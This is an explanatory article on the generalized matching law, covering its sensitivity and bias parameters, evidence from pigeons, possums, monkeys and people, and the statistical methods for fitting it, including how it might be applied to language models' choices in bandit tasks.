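# Fitting the generalized matching law to language-model choices: what sensitivity and bias would measure

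## What is the generalized matching law, and what do its two parameters say?

The generalized matching law is an equation from the experimental study of animal choice. It describes a chooser that repeatedly faces the same two options and collects rewards from both at different rates, and it relates the ratio of choices to the ratio of rewards through two adjustable parameters. Sensitivity measures how much the choice ratio changes when the reward ratio changes, and bias measures any constant preference for one option. Researchers have fitted the equation to the pecking of pigeons and hens, and to basketball players' mix of two-point and three-point shots.

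Experimenters have begun to give language models the same kind of repeated choice, but nobody appears to have published a fit of the equation to a language model's choices. For now, we have to use the animal research, and experiments that used other measures, to infer what the equation's two parameters would show about a language model.

### Herrnstein's matching relation

Herrnstein reported the original relation in 1961, in *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response as a Function of Frequency of Reinforcement*, from an experiment with three pigeons. Each bird could peck either of two keys, and a peck sometimes gave it four seconds' access to grain. Each key ran on its own interval schedule. Food became available at irregular intervals around a set mean and stayed available until the bird pecked that key. Herrnstein chose pairs of mean intervals that held the total supply at one delivery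 every 1.5 minutes. The pairs were 3 and 3 minutes, 2.25 and 4.5, 1.8 and 9, and 1.5 minutes on one key with no food on the other. He also penalised switching by withholding food for 1.5 seconds after a bird changed keys.

The birds worked under each pair for between 17 and 45 daily sessions, and Herrnstein pooled the last five. The share of pecks that a key received was close to the share of food that it had supplied, with a largest gap of about 8%. If B1 and B2 are the numbers of choices of the two options, and r1 and r2 the rewards that the chooser got from them, the relation is

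B1 / (B1 + B2) = r1 / (r1 + r2)

Cross-multiplying and cancelling gives the same relation as a ratio:

B1 / B2 = r1 / r2

*The Matching Law* (Poling, Edwards and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with invented data. A pigeon gets 60 rewards from one key and 30 from the other, and it pecks the first key 2,680 times and the second 1,320 times. The first key therefore provides 0.67 of the rewards and receives 0.67 of the pecks. Psychologists call this equality strict matching.

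Herrnstein explained matching by supposing that a bird pecks each key at a rate proportional to the food it gets there, with the same constant of proportionality for both keys. The constant cancels when we calculate each key's share of the pecks, so the shares of pecks equal the shares of food, even though the bird never compares the two keys. He conceded that experiments with a single key had not found such a simple proportional relationship.

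The match also depended on the penalty for switching keys. In some sessions without that penalty, two of the birds gave only 50% and 56% of their pecks to a key that supplied about 66% of the food.

### The generalized equation

In 1974 the behaviour analyst William Baum proposed a version with room for such departures. In the notation used here, it is

B1 / B2 = b (r1 / r2)^a

The exponent a is sensitivity and the multiplier b is bias. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the power function into the equation of a straight line:

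log(B1 / B2) = a log(r1 / r2) + log b

On log axes, then, sensitivity is the slope and log b is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis. That crossing is the point where log(r1 / r2) is zero, which is to say where both options pay the same. (The letters differ between authors. Baum (2012), in *Mathematics and Theory in Behavior Analysis*, writes s for sensitivity, and Poling and colleagues write c for bias.)

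On a log scale, equal imbalances in opposite directions, such as ratios of 2 and 1/2, lie equally far from zero. Logarithms also make departures from matching easier to recognise. Poling and colleagues point out that a plot of plain proportions bends into an S when sensitivity exceeds 1 and bows to one side when there is a bias, whereas the log plot stays straight in both cases.

When a and b both equal 1, the equation reduces to Herrnstein's. A sensitivity below 1 is called undermatching. The choice ratio is then less extreme than the reward ratio, so the poorer option gets more choices than strict matching would give it. A sensitivity above 1 is called overmatching, and the choice ratio is then more extreme than the reward ratio. Doubling the reward ratio multiplies the choice ratio by 2^a, whatever the bias. Bias multiplies the choice ratio by the same factor at every reward ratio. A b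 of 3 means three choices of option 1 for every choice of option 2 when the two give equal rewards, and a b of 1/3 means the reverse.

The table below applies the equation to a chooser who makes 100 choices, first with option 1 giving twice as much reward as option 2, then with equal rewards, then with option 2 giving twice as much.

| Sensitivity a | Bias b | B1/B2 when option 1 pays double | Choices of option 1 in that case | Choices of option 1 at equal pay | Choices of option 1 when option 2 pays double |
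|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.41 | 59 | 50 | 41 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 67 | 50 | 33 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4.24 | 81 | 75 | 68 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 86 | 75 | 60 |
| 2 | 3 | 12 | 92 | 75 | 43 |

When option 1 gives twice the reward of option 2, a highly sensitive, unbiased chooser (80 choices of option 1) looks almost the same as an insensitive one with a strong bias towards option 1 (81 choices). Reversing the rewards distinguishes them, because the first chooser then picks option 1 only 20 times, while the second still picks it 68 times. For the same reason, that evidence alone doesn't show that the two pigeons that gave half their pecks, or little more, to a key with two thirds of the food were undermatching. A bias towards the other key could also have produced those figures.

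Undermatching is common in animal experiments of Herrnstein's type, but it does not necessarily mean that the animal is choosing badly. Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law*, note that strict matching earns the most reward in some circumstances but not in others. A sensitivity of 1 is a reference point, and a chooser may earn more with a higher or lower sensitivity, depending on how the experimenter arranges the rewards.

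### What counts as reward, and what counts as choice

In this literature, a "reward" (technically a "reinforcer") is an event that follows a choice and that the experimenter can count or measure, such as a delivery of grain, not a feeling of pleasure. In the basic equation, r1 and r2 are the numbers or rates of these events. Rewards can also differ in amount and in how soon they arrive, and researchers extend the equation by adding a ratio with its own exponent for each of these. A chooser therefore has a separate sensitivity to each feature of reward, and might respond strongly to its frequency but hardly at all to its amount.

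Herrnstein's relation concerns obtained rewards, which are those the chooser collects. These can differ from programmed rewards, which are the rates or amounts the experimenter sets. For example, if a schedule makes food available every three minutes on average, a slow pigeon will collect it less often than that.

The left-hand side of the equation also needs care, because B1 and B2 are totals. After a single choice of option 1, the choice ratio is one to zero, which is undefined. Baum makes the more general point that a rate of responding does not exist at an instant and can only be assessed over a span of time. He uses "choice" to mean how an animal divides its behaviour among the activities open to it.

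Very different sequences of decisions can therefore yield the same data point. Suppose a chooser picks option 1 on 200 occasions out of 300. It might have chosen at random each time with a two-in-three chance of option 1, repeated the pattern one, one, two throughout, or picked option 1 for the first 200 choices and option 2 for the rest. All three sequences have a choice ratio of 2, so the equation cannot be used to distinguish them. Koß and colleagues accordingly describe the generalized matching law as an account of average behaviour once it has settled down, and use other models for how behaviour changes from one trial to the next.

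Poling and colleagues call the equation a reasonable description after the fact. It is not a law in the sense used in physics. To predict how an animal will divide its choices, a researcher needs enough of its earlier data to estimate a and b, and must also know that the conditions have not changed since.

### What a language model's choices look like

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a computational system that can predict the next word from the words before it. The units are actually tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model's context is the text it predicts from, including any text it has already produced. Given a context, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software then picks one token, adds it to the context and repeats.

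The probabilities come from scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. Before this step the software can divide all the logits by a number called the temperature. With u for a token's logit and T for the temperature, the probability of token i is

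p(i) = exp(u(i) / T) / [sum over all tokens j of exp(u(j) / T)]

In their textbook chapter *Large Language Models* (2026), Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a vocabulary of four words whose logits are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. At a temperature of 1, the top word has a probability of 0.44. That rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1, where the software picks the same word nearly every time. At a temperature of 10, the four words are almost equally likely. The same logits can therefore produce nearly constant or nearly random choices, so any sensitivity estimated from a model's sampled choices will depend in part on the temperature. Not every model lets the user set it. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores any temperature it receives, and OpenAI cautions in its *Create chat completion* documentation that support for such parameters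 differs between models, particularly the newer reasoning models.

A pigeon carries its experience of the keys from one session to the next, but prompting a language model does not change its weights, the numbers set by training. The experimenter therefore has to put past outcomes into the context if they are to influence the next choice. Jurafsky and Martin call improvement that comes from the context, without a change to the weights, in-context learning. The reward in this type of choice experiment is a line of text reporting what happened, not the reward signal that developers use to adjust the weights during training.

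A recent experiment shows what the data look like. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, gave three models a bandit task, meaning a repeated choice between options that each pay with a fixed probability. The instructions cast the model as a space explorer looking for gold coins on two planets with unknown odds. A condensed version of the prompt would be:

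> Choose Planet X or Planet Y each round and find as much gold as you can. Trial 1: Planet X, 100 coins. Trial 2: Planet X, nothing. Trial 3: Planet Y, nothing. Where will you go in trial 4? Planet

The model completes the last line with one token, X or Y. The experimenter's program then determines whether that planet gives a reward, adds the result to the history and prompts the model again. Wang and colleagues ran 100 consecutive trials this way and repeated the run 200 times for each combination of model, reward condition and sampling setting. In one reward condition, both planets gave a reward with probability 0.25. In the other, Planet X gave a reward with probability 0.75 and Planet Y with probability 0.25. Wang and colleagues analysed the choices with a model of trial-by-trial learning and did not fit the matching equation.

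A matching analysis would reduce each run to four counts. Suppose a model visits Planet X 80 times and finds gold on 40 of those visits, and visits Planet Y 20 times and finds gold on 5. The choice ratio is 4 and the reward ratio is 8. Their base-10 logarithms, 0.60 and 0.90, give one point on the graph. Rerunning the task with different odds gives another, and a line fitted to several such points gives the two parameters.

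The equation may not suit data of this kind. Poling and colleagues say that no version of it adequately describes choice in separate trials, as opposed to free pecking over time, and that the basic research behind it did not deal with behaviour under verbal instructions. The planet task uses both separate trials and verbal instructions. Koß and colleagues are less restrictive about separate trials, and write the law in counts of trials for animals on two-option bandit tasks.

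If the equation does describe the model's choices, sensitivity measures how strongly visits shift toward Planet X when its rewards increase relative to Planet Y's. Bias measures any preference that remains when the rewards are equal. A model might favour Planet X regardless of its rewards, perhaps because the instructions mention it first or because the letter X is the more likely token, and a single value of b would not show which.

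## What have sensitivity and bias turned out to reflect in animals and people?

Most fits of the generalized matching law to animals' choices give a sensitivity somewhat below 1, which is called undermatching. Baum's 1979 survey of early results, *Matching, Undermatching, and Overmatching in Studies of Choice*, covered 103 data sets from 23 studies and found a median sensitivity of 0.83 for counts of responses. At that sensitivity, an option that gives eight times as much reward as the other gets about 5.6 times as many choices. Wearden and Burgess's *Matching Since Baum (1979)* (1982) surveyed about 120 fits and found a mean sensitivity of 0.87 for responses in work from outside the laboratory of the psychologist Michael Davison. Several of the human subjects had sensitivities above 1, so undermatching is not universal.

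Typical sensitivity has changed little in later work. *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* (2026) still gives about 0.8 for non-human animals, with a fitted line that accounts for at least 90% of the variation in their log choice ratios. The range of species has grown, and *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal* (2025) lists flies, mice and monkeys alongside pigeons, rats and humans.

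### What bias has reflected

Wearden and Burgess found that bias tended to follow asymmetries in the apparatus. For example, if one key is easier to peck than the other, we would expect a bird to favour it even when both keys supply the same amount of food.

Experimenters can also create a bias deliberately. In *Contingency discriminability, matching, and bias in the concurrent-schedule responding of possums* (2003), Bron, Sumpter and colleagues gave brushtail possums two levers with equal interval schedules but different foods. One lever produced flaked barley with carob chips, and the other produced Coco Pops, coconut or a salted version of the barley mixture. A possum might press the left lever more often because it likes the food there or because it likes the left side, so they tested each pair of foods twice, swapping the sides.

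The swap lets the experimenter calculate the two preferences separately. Let q be the strength of the possum's preference for barley over the other food, and b the strength of its preference for the left lever, both expressed as ratios. When the two levers deliver food equally often, the ratio of left presses to right presses should be b × q with barley on the left and b / q with barley on the right. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives q², and multiplying them gives b². Suppose a possum presses left 3 times as often as right when barley is on the left, and 0.75 times as often after the swap. Then q² is 4 and b² is 2.25, so the possum favours barley by 2 to 1 and the left lever by 1.5 to 1. Without the swap, the experimenter would have seen only a bias of 3 and might have attributed all of it to a preference for barley.

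In the experiment, coconut and barley with 6% salt produced the largest biases towards the plain mixture, and Coco Pops produced hardly any. On the log scale, the fitted bias was therefore the sum of everything apart from reward rate that made one lever more attractive.

### Why the slope falls below 1

Sensitivity has been harder to explain. In *Deviation from the matching law reflects an optimal strategy*, Iigaya, Ahmadian and colleagues (2019) list several causes that others have proposed for undermatching, including poor discrimination between the options and noise in the brain's decision-making. They propose another cause, learning over several timescales.

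Discrimination can fail in more than one way. A pigeon may find it hard to tell two coloured keys apart, or it may lose track of which key produced which reward. Davison and Jenkins built a model of the latter kind of confusion in 1985. As Bron and colleagues present it, the model is

B1 / B2 = c (d r1 + r2) / (d r2 + r1)

where c is bias and d measures how well the animal can tell which option produced each reward. If it cannot tell at all, d is 1. The numerator and denominator are then equal, and the choice ratio stays at c whatever the rewards. As d increases without limit, the formula approaches strict matching, apart from any bias. A d of 10 is equivalent to crediting one reward in eleven to the wrong option. An animal that had received 80 rewards on the left and 20 on the right would behave as if it had received about 75 and 25, and would choose the left 2.9 times as often as the right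 instead of 4 times.

Davison and Jenkins preferred d to the exponent a because confusion could explain undermatching, whereas "sensitivity" only names it. But their model cannot produce overmatching, and they suggested that some reports of overmatching were due to chance. When Bron and colleagues fitted both equations to the possums' choices, the equations fit equally well, but some values of d had no sensible interpretation.

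Easy switching is another possible cause of undermatching. In some sessions without a penalty for changing keys, two of Herrnstein's pigeons split their pecks almost evenly. Dreyfus, DePorto-Callan and Pesillo (1993), in *Changeover contingencies and choice on concurrent schedules*, compared two kinds of penalty in the same three pigeons. In one half of each 90-minute session, a single peck on a separate key switched the bird to the other schedule, but its pecks there could not produce food for the next two seconds. In the other half, switching took five pecks, and the next peck could then produce food. The birds undermatched with the delay and overmatched with the five-peck requirement.

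Dreyfus and colleagues attribute the difference to what the birds did just after switching. Food had often become available on a schedule while the bird was away, so the birds pecked rapidly through the delay on both schedules. A bird that alternates between two schedules arrives at each about equally often, so the delays add a similar number of pecks to both totals. If a bird makes 80 pecks on one schedule and 20 on the other outside the delays, the ratio is 4. Another 20 pecks on each during the delays bring the totals to 100 and 40, and the ratio drops to 2.5. With the five-peck rule, the first peck on the poorer schedule often produced food, and the birds made few pecks there before leaving. The possum data are consistent with this account, since the animals showed almost no food preference during their two-second delay and generally a stronger one afterwards.

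Slopes based on the time the pigeons spent on each schedule were closer to 1 and did not differ significantly between the two penalties. The slope therefore also depends on which behaviour the researcher counts. Taylor and Davison had argued in 1983 that this kind of overmatching disappears if the totals include the pecks and time spent on switching, though Baum disagreed with counting them.

Undermatching could also come from randomness. An animal that matches on most trials and chooses at random on the rest will, on average, divide its choices more evenly than the rewards are divided. *Policy compression*, a conference abstract, describes a related account in which animals seek reward but also try to limit cognitive effort, measured as the mutual information between their situation and their actions. This measure is high when knowing the situation makes the animal's actions much easier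 to predict. An animal can lower it by behaving more alike in different situations, and its choices will then shift less when the rewards change.

Iigaya and colleagues argue that undermatching, which these explanations mostly treat as a shortcoming, can be part of a good strategy when the world keeps changing. They analysed the choices of two monkeys that looked at one of two coloured targets to get a drop of water. A reward assigned to a target stayed there until the monkey chose it. Matching is the best random strategy in this setup if the reward rates stay fixed, but here the ratio between them changed without warning about every 100 trials, and could be 8:1, 6:1, 3:1 or 1:1. The monkeys nearly always undermatched, and they collected a larger fraction of the available rewards when they undermatched more.

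The proposed reason is a trade-off between two kinds of error. A monkey that relies on its last few trials notices a change quickly but can be misled by a short run of luck, while one that averages over a very long period gets a steady estimate that is out of date. Iigaya and colleagues propose a model that keeps two running averages of reward for each target. In one illustration, the fast average covers roughly the last 5 trials, with a weight of 0.7, and the slow one covers roughly 10,000, with a weight of 0.3. The model adds the weighted averages for each target and chooses that target with a probability equal to its share of the total. Because both colours yielded about the same reward over the whole experiment, the slow average pulls the choices towards half and half.

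The monkeys undermatched more when their estimated memory for past rewards was longer, and longer memory was associated with steadier estimates of the reward rates, as the account predicts. But this evidence is correlational and comes from only two animals, and something else that varied from day to day could have changed both their memory and their success.

The slow average could also produce a bias. If one colour had yielded more reward over the long run, the same mechanism would shift choices towards that colour even in a block where both yielded equal reward. In a straight-line fit, this effect of earlier rewards would appear as a preference for the colour.

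### The same slope from different causes

Some of these mechanisms are indistinguishable in the data that the matching law uses. Let R be the share of recent rewards that came from option 1, and consider three choosers with no other bias:

- A random chooser matches on 70% of trials and tosses a coin on the other 30%. Its average share of choices for option 1 is 0.7R + 0.3 × 0.5.
- A confused chooser credits 15% of its rewards to the wrong option and matches the rewards as credited. Its share is 0.85R + 0.15(1 − R).
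- A slow learner gives a weight of 0.7 to recent rewards and 0.3 to a long-run average in which both options paid equally. Its average share is 0.7R + 0.3 × 0.5.

All three expressions simplify to 0.15 + 0.7R. The table below shows the resulting choices at the reward ratios from the monkey experiment.

| Reward ratio r1/r2 | Share of rewards from option 1 | Share of choices of option 1, all three choosers | Choice ratio B1/B2 |
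|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 2.08 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 3.39 |

A straight line fitted to these points and their mirror images on log axes has a slope of about 0.61 and no bias. The points bend slightly away from the line, but in the same way for all three choosers, so a closer look at the fit would not tell the choosers apart either.

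To tell the three choosers apart, an experimenter would have to change something other than the current reward ratio. For example, option 1 could give more reward than option 2 for a very long time before the two become equal. The slow learner would keep favouring option 1 long after the random and confused choosers had stopped. Marking every reward with its source should raise the confused chooser's slope without changing the other two.

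The same problem would arise with a language model. A fitted sensitivity of 0.6 might come from random sampling, from mistakes in reading the reward history, or from giving weight to rewards much earlier in the context. Each cause would call for a different remedy, and the slope alone doesn't show which one is responsible.

### One line or two?

The confusion model differs from the generalized matching law when the reward ratio is extreme, because it limits the choice ratio to at most c × d, while the matching law sets no limit. In 1995, Davison and Jones reported deviations from the matching law that favoured the confusion model.

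Baum, Schwendiman and Bell (1999), in *Choice, contingency discrimination, and foraging theory*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained four pigeons on eight or nine pairs of interval schedules each, with reward ratios as high as 532 to 1, and the generalized matching law described the choices more accurately. They thought Davison and Jones's birds probably had trouble telling the stimuli apart.

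But Baum, Schwendiman and Bell also questioned whether a single line was the right description. The usual analysis compares left with right. When they instead compared the richer option with the poorer one, whichever side it was on, the sensitivities were about 1, but there was a bias towards the poorer option. The birds spent most of their time at the richer option and made brief visits to the poorer one. These visits were about the same length throughout, but were too frequent for strict matching.

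Suppose a bird's ratio of choices between the richer and poorer keys is always 0.7 times the ratio of their rewards. If the left key gives 2, 4 or 8 times as many rewards as the right, the bird chooses it 1.4, 2.8 or 5.6 times as often. On log axes, these points lie on a line with a slope of 1, a little below the strict-matching line. When the right key is richer by the same ratios, the points lie on another line with a slope of 1, a little above strict matching. A single line fitted to all six points runs from the upper set to the lower set, so it has a slope of only 0.78, with no bias.

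That sensitivity is close to the typical animal result, but this bird responds to changes in the reward ratio exactly as strict matching requires as long as the same key remains the richer one. The usual fit misrepresents a bias towards the poorer option as low sensitivity. This bias doesn't appear in the fitted left–right bias because the poorer option changes sides and the effects cancel out. Baum, Schwendiman and Bell report that the pattern of deviations from the single line supported their account. Their study used only four pigeons, so it doesn't establish that all undermatching has the same source, but it is a good reason to plot the individual points before interpreting a slope.

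### Undermatching one choice at a time

If undermatching comes from visiting the poorer option too often, it should show in how an animal responds to individual rewards and failures. *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* (Trepka, Spitmaan and colleagues, 2021) examined this in 16 mice and four monkeys. The mice licked a left or right tube for water, and the monkeys looked at one of two shapes for juice. One option paid more often than the other, and the odds switched without warning. For each of 3,319 blocks of mouse trials and 2,212 blocks of monkey trials, Trepka and colleagues measured undermatching as the gap between the animal's share of choices and its share of rewards, without fitting an exponent.

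They first tried some simple statistics: how often the animal won, how often it repeated its previous choice, how often it stayed after a win, and how often it switched after a loss. Together these explained 31% of the variance in the mice and 34% in the monkeys. When they added the tendency to repeat a choice beyond what chance would produce, the figures rose to 48% and 49%. (Repetition can be more extreme in language models, some of which show lock-in, settling on one option early in a run and seldom trying the other again.)

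Trepka and colleagues then devised measures based on entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. One of these captures how uncertain a mouse's next choice is after it has chosen the poorer side and got nothing. If the mouse always switches sides on the next trial, the entropy is zero. If it switches nine times in ten, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and if it switches half the time, it is 1 bit. The full measure also depends on how often the mouse chooses the poorer side and gets nothing. This measure alone explained 50% of the variance in undermatching in the mice and 41% in the monkeys.

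A mouse that wavers after a failure on the poorer side, instead of reliably leaving, will often choose that side again and so undermatch more. Part of the link is built into the measure, because an animal that chooses the poorer option more often also has more occasions of the kind that the measure counts. The measure predicts undermatching only in the statistical sense, since both quantities come from the same block of choices. The finding narrows down where undermatching arises but does not settle why the animal wavers. It might be confused about the odds, choosing partly at random, or still influenced by an earlier block in which that side was the better one.

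Trepka and colleagues also found that learning models that fit individual choices reasonably well can fail to reproduce how much matching varies from block to block. A model that fits single choices well can therefore still give the wrong sensitivity. They got better results by adding components for the animal's tendency to stay with or leave an option.

### Sensitivity as a measure of a person

Some researchers have used sensitivity to compare groups of people, as one might use it to compare language models. Li, Lai and colleagues (2014), in *Inferring reward prediction errors in patients with schizophrenia*, tested 45 patients and 24 healthy controls. On each of 480 trials, participants chose a card from one of two decks and won one point or nothing. One deck was three or six times as likely to yield a point as the other, and the better deck changed after each block of 70 to 90 trials.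 Li and colleagues divided the patients into 26 with more severe delusions or hallucinations and 19 with milder ones or none. They fitted the matching law to trials 21 to 70 of each block, after choices had had time to settle.

| Group | Sensitivity | Variance explained by the line | Mean points won | Learning rate | Choice perseveration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 0.37 | 80% | 174.5 | 0.71 | 4.11 |
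| Patients, milder symptoms | 0.32 | 70% | 171.7 | 0.85 | 4.16 |
| Patients, more severe symptoms | 0.31 | 54% | 168.2 | 0.86 | 2.91 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the patients were worse at dividing their choices in line with the rewards, but the evidence is fairly weak. The differences in slope are small, and one-tailed tests against the controls gave p-values of 0.05 for the milder group and 0.03 for the more severe group. Those tests had 188 and 219 degrees of freedom, several times the number of participants, which suggests that the analysis treated blocks from the same person as independent observations. The groups did not differ significantly in points won. All the patients were taking antipsychotic drugs, which Li and colleagues acknowledge could account for differences from the controls.

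The last two columns of the table come from a model of trial-by-trial learning. The learning rate is how much each new outcome changes a person's estimate of a deck, and choice perseveration is how consistently the person chooses the deck with the higher estimate. The two patient groups had almost the same sensitivity and learning rate, but the group with more severe symptoms had much lower choice perseveration, a difference that sensitivity alone doesn't show.

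All three slopes are also less than half the median in Baum's survey. This doesn't show that people are less sensitive to reward than pigeons, because the tasks were so different. For instance, an unchosen card did not hold its reward until the participant came back to it. The slopes differ much more between this task and the typical animal experiment than between patients and controls. Sensitivity can therefore be compared between individuals only if they have done the same task.

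Even on the same task, the equation may describe one group better than another. *Large-N Rat Data Enables Phenotyping of Risky Decision-Making* (2022) reports that, on a gambling task, rats with a brain injury had lower sensitivity and a stronger bias towards the risky options than uninjured rats. But the fitted line explained only 39% of the variance in the uninjured rats and 11% in the injured ones. When a line fits this badly, its slope is a poor summary of the animals' behavior, and a difference between two such slopes is hard to interpret.

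### Is the law a tautology?

Howard Rachlin raised a more basic problem in 1971, in *On the Tautology of the Matching Law*. Researchers can count food deliveries, but they have to infer how much an animal values one food over another from its choices. If a possum presses the barley lever twice as often as the coconut lever when both deliver food at the same rate, they conclude that barley is worth twice as much to it. The possum's choices then match the values of the foods because the researchers calculated those values from the choices, and they could have found values that satisfied the law whatever the possum had done.

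Baum accepted much of this in 2012. His most general version of the law gives each feature of reward its own exponent and multiplies the results into a single value for each option. An option's share of behaviour equals its share of the total value. Baum allows that this may be considered a tautology but calls it a useful one, because it gives researchers a framework for studying how animals divide their time among everything they could be doing.

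The reply is reasonable as a defence of a framework, though a framework cannot explain why an animal has the exponents it has. The law can be refuted when researchers take a value from one set of choices and use it to predict another. Bron and colleagues did something close to this. After measuring the possums' bias against salted barley at equal reward rates, they varied the rates to see whether the bias stayed constant. Straight lines fitted the resulting choices well, though they could have fitted badly. The two-parameter equation could also fit badly whenever a single slope has to fit three or more reward ratios, but not when there are only two, because a straight line can pass exactly through any two points at different reward ratios.

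## How are the two parameters estimated from repeated choices?

To collect points for a matching fit, researchers usually hold each reward ratio constant and count choices only once they have settled. In *A Free-Operant Reward-Tracking Paradigm to Study Neural Mechanisms and Neurochemical Modulation*, for example, three rats each worked under five pairs of schedules, in an order that varied between rats. Each pair ran for three days, and the researchers counted responses only on the third. The fit is simple enough to do in a spreadsheet, and Reed and Dixon (2009) explain how in *Using Microsoft Office Excel 2007 to Conduct Generalized Matching Analyses*.

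Four or five reward ratios are a sensible minimum, because a line fits any two points exactly, even when the model is wrong. The ratios should also lie on both sides of 1. If option 1 always gives more reward, the experimenter has to extend the line beyond the data to estimate bias at equal reward, and any error in the slope causes an error in that estimate.

### A worked example

Suppose a language model makes 200 choices at each of five reward ratios, with the invented results below. The logarithms are to base 10.

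| Reward ratio r1/r2 | Choices of option 1 | Choices of option 2 | Log reward ratio | Log choice ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:4 | 66 | 134 | −0.602 | −0.308 |
| 1:2 | 93 | 107 | −0.301 | −0.061 |
| 1:1 | 120 | 80 | 0 | 0.176 |
| 2:1 | 145 | 55 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| 4:1 | 164 | 36 | 0.602 | 0.659 |

The traditional method is least squares, which finds the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances from the points. The log reward ratios average zero, which simplifies the arithmetic. Multiplying each log reward ratio by its log choice ratio and adding the five products gives 0.727, and the squared log reward ratios add up to 0.906. The slope, a, is the first total divided by the second, or 0.80. The intercept is the average log choice ratio, 0.177, so b is 10^0.177, or 1.50.

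This model undermatches, and when the two options are rewarded equally, it chooses option 1 three times for every two choices of option 2. In real data, the count at each ratio would typically vary by six or seven in either direction, even if each choice were an independent random draw.

### The same equation as a logistic regression

Let p be the probability that the chooser picks option 1 on a given occasion. The ratio p / (1 − p) then takes the place of B1/B2, and the generalized matching law becomes

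ln[p / (1 − p)] = ln b + a ln(r1 / r2)

The left-hand side is the log odds, and an equation of this form is a logistic regression with slope a and intercept ln b. Switching from base 10 to natural logarithms rescales both axes equally, so the slope stays the same. Killeen (2015), in *The logistics of choice*, rebuilt the matching law in this form, which does not treat a sensitivity of 1 as special.

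Software usually fits a logistic regression by maximum likelihood, which finds the values of a and b that make the observed choices most probable. For the worked example, this gives a = 0.80 and b = 1.51, almost the same as the least-squares estimates.

The two methods can give different estimates when some choices are lopsided. Moving one choice from option 2 to option 1 turns a split of 120 to 80 into 121 to 79, and the choice ratio rises from 1.50 to 1.53. The same change turns a split of 198 to 2 into 199 to 1, and the ratio rises from 99 to 199. Least squares gives both points equal weight. Logistic regression weights each condition by n × p × (1 − p), where n is the number of choices and p is the probability of choosing option 1, so the 120 to 80 split has a weight of 48 and the 198 to 2 split has a weight of about 2.

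Donnelly and Verkuilen, in *Empirical logit analysis is not logistic regression*, compared the two approaches on simulated data. A straight-line fit to log ratios of counts generally gave biased estimates when proportions were close to 0 or 1, especially when each proportion was based on few observations. In some circumstances the bias also produced spurious interactions, in which an effect appears to differ between groups or conditions but does not. A difference in sensitivity between two language models is an interaction, so least squares could make one model appear to follow reward more closely than the other when it does not.

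### How many independent choices are there?

Logistic regression also gives standard errors. In the worked example, the standard error of a is about 0.07, so its 95% interval is 0.66 to 0.95. Strict matching, where a equals 1, is just outside this interval. The interval for b is 1.31 to 1.72.

Those figures assume a thousand independent choices, but a language model's choices would not be independent if it made many of them in one context. Each choice would depend on the earlier choices and their outcomes, so a lucky reward early in a run can influence all the later choices.

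Suppose the 200 choices at each ratio came from 10 runs of 20, each starting with an empty history. A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of choices in a run and ρ is the correlation between choices in the same run. If ρ is 0.2, the standard error of a rises from 0.07 to 0.16, and the interval widens to 0.48 to 1.12. If every choice in a run repeats the first, ρ is 1 and each run contributes only one independent choice. The standard error is then 0.33, and the interval runs from 0.15 to 1.45.

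The run should therefore be the unit of analysis. The experimenter can do this with a bootstrap, drawing whole runs at random, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, then refitting the equation. After many repetitions, the standard deviation of the slopes gives a standard error that allows for dependence within runs. Counted this way, the planet experiment of Wang, Ward and Zhang had 200 independent units in each condition, although the models made 20,000 choices.

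Additional runs also provide almost no new information if the temperature is close to zero and the program delivers the same sequence of rewards each time, because the runs will be nearly identical.

### Zero counts and exclusive choice

If a chooser never picks one of the options at some reward ratio, its choice ratio there is zero or infinity, and neither has a usable logarithm. *Large-N Rat Data Enables Phenotyping of Risky Decision-Making* replaced counts of zero with 1, but the analysis then can't distinguish a chooser that never tried an option from one that tried it once. *Adding 0.5 to cells when calculating odds ratios*, a statistics page from the MRC CBU, a British brain-research unit, cites work showing that adding 0.5 to every count minimises the bias in the log of an odds ratio.

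Li and colleagues instead excluded any block in which a participant won nothing from one of the two decks. Such a block has no usable reward ratio, but participants who nearly always pick the richer deck produce more of these blocks than those who divide their choices evenly, so the exclusion removes some of the strongest responses to reward.

Occasional zeros do little harm, but a chooser that always takes the richer option produces zeros at every unequal ratio. Suppose such a chooser faces the same five reward ratios as before and splits its choices evenly at 1:1. Least squares then gives the following sensitivities.

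| Choices at each ratio | a, with zeros replaced by 1 | a, with 0.5 added to every count |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.39 | 3.99 |
| 200 | 4.59 | 5.19 |
| 1,000 | 5.98 | 6.58 |

The chooser behaves identically in all six cases. The differences come entirely from the correction and the number of choices.

The estimates can also contradict the data. A chooser with a true sensitivity of 4.59 and no bias would pick the poorer option about 8 times in 200 at a reward ratio of 2:1, but this one never did. If its choices are independent, zero out of 200 implies with 95% confidence that it picks the poorer option less than 1.5% of the time, so its sensitivity is at least about 6. That lower bound is more informative than any of the corrected slopes. To estimate sensitivity, the experimenter would need reward ratios closer to 1. At 1.2:1, even a sensitivity of 6 gives a choice ratio of only about 3.

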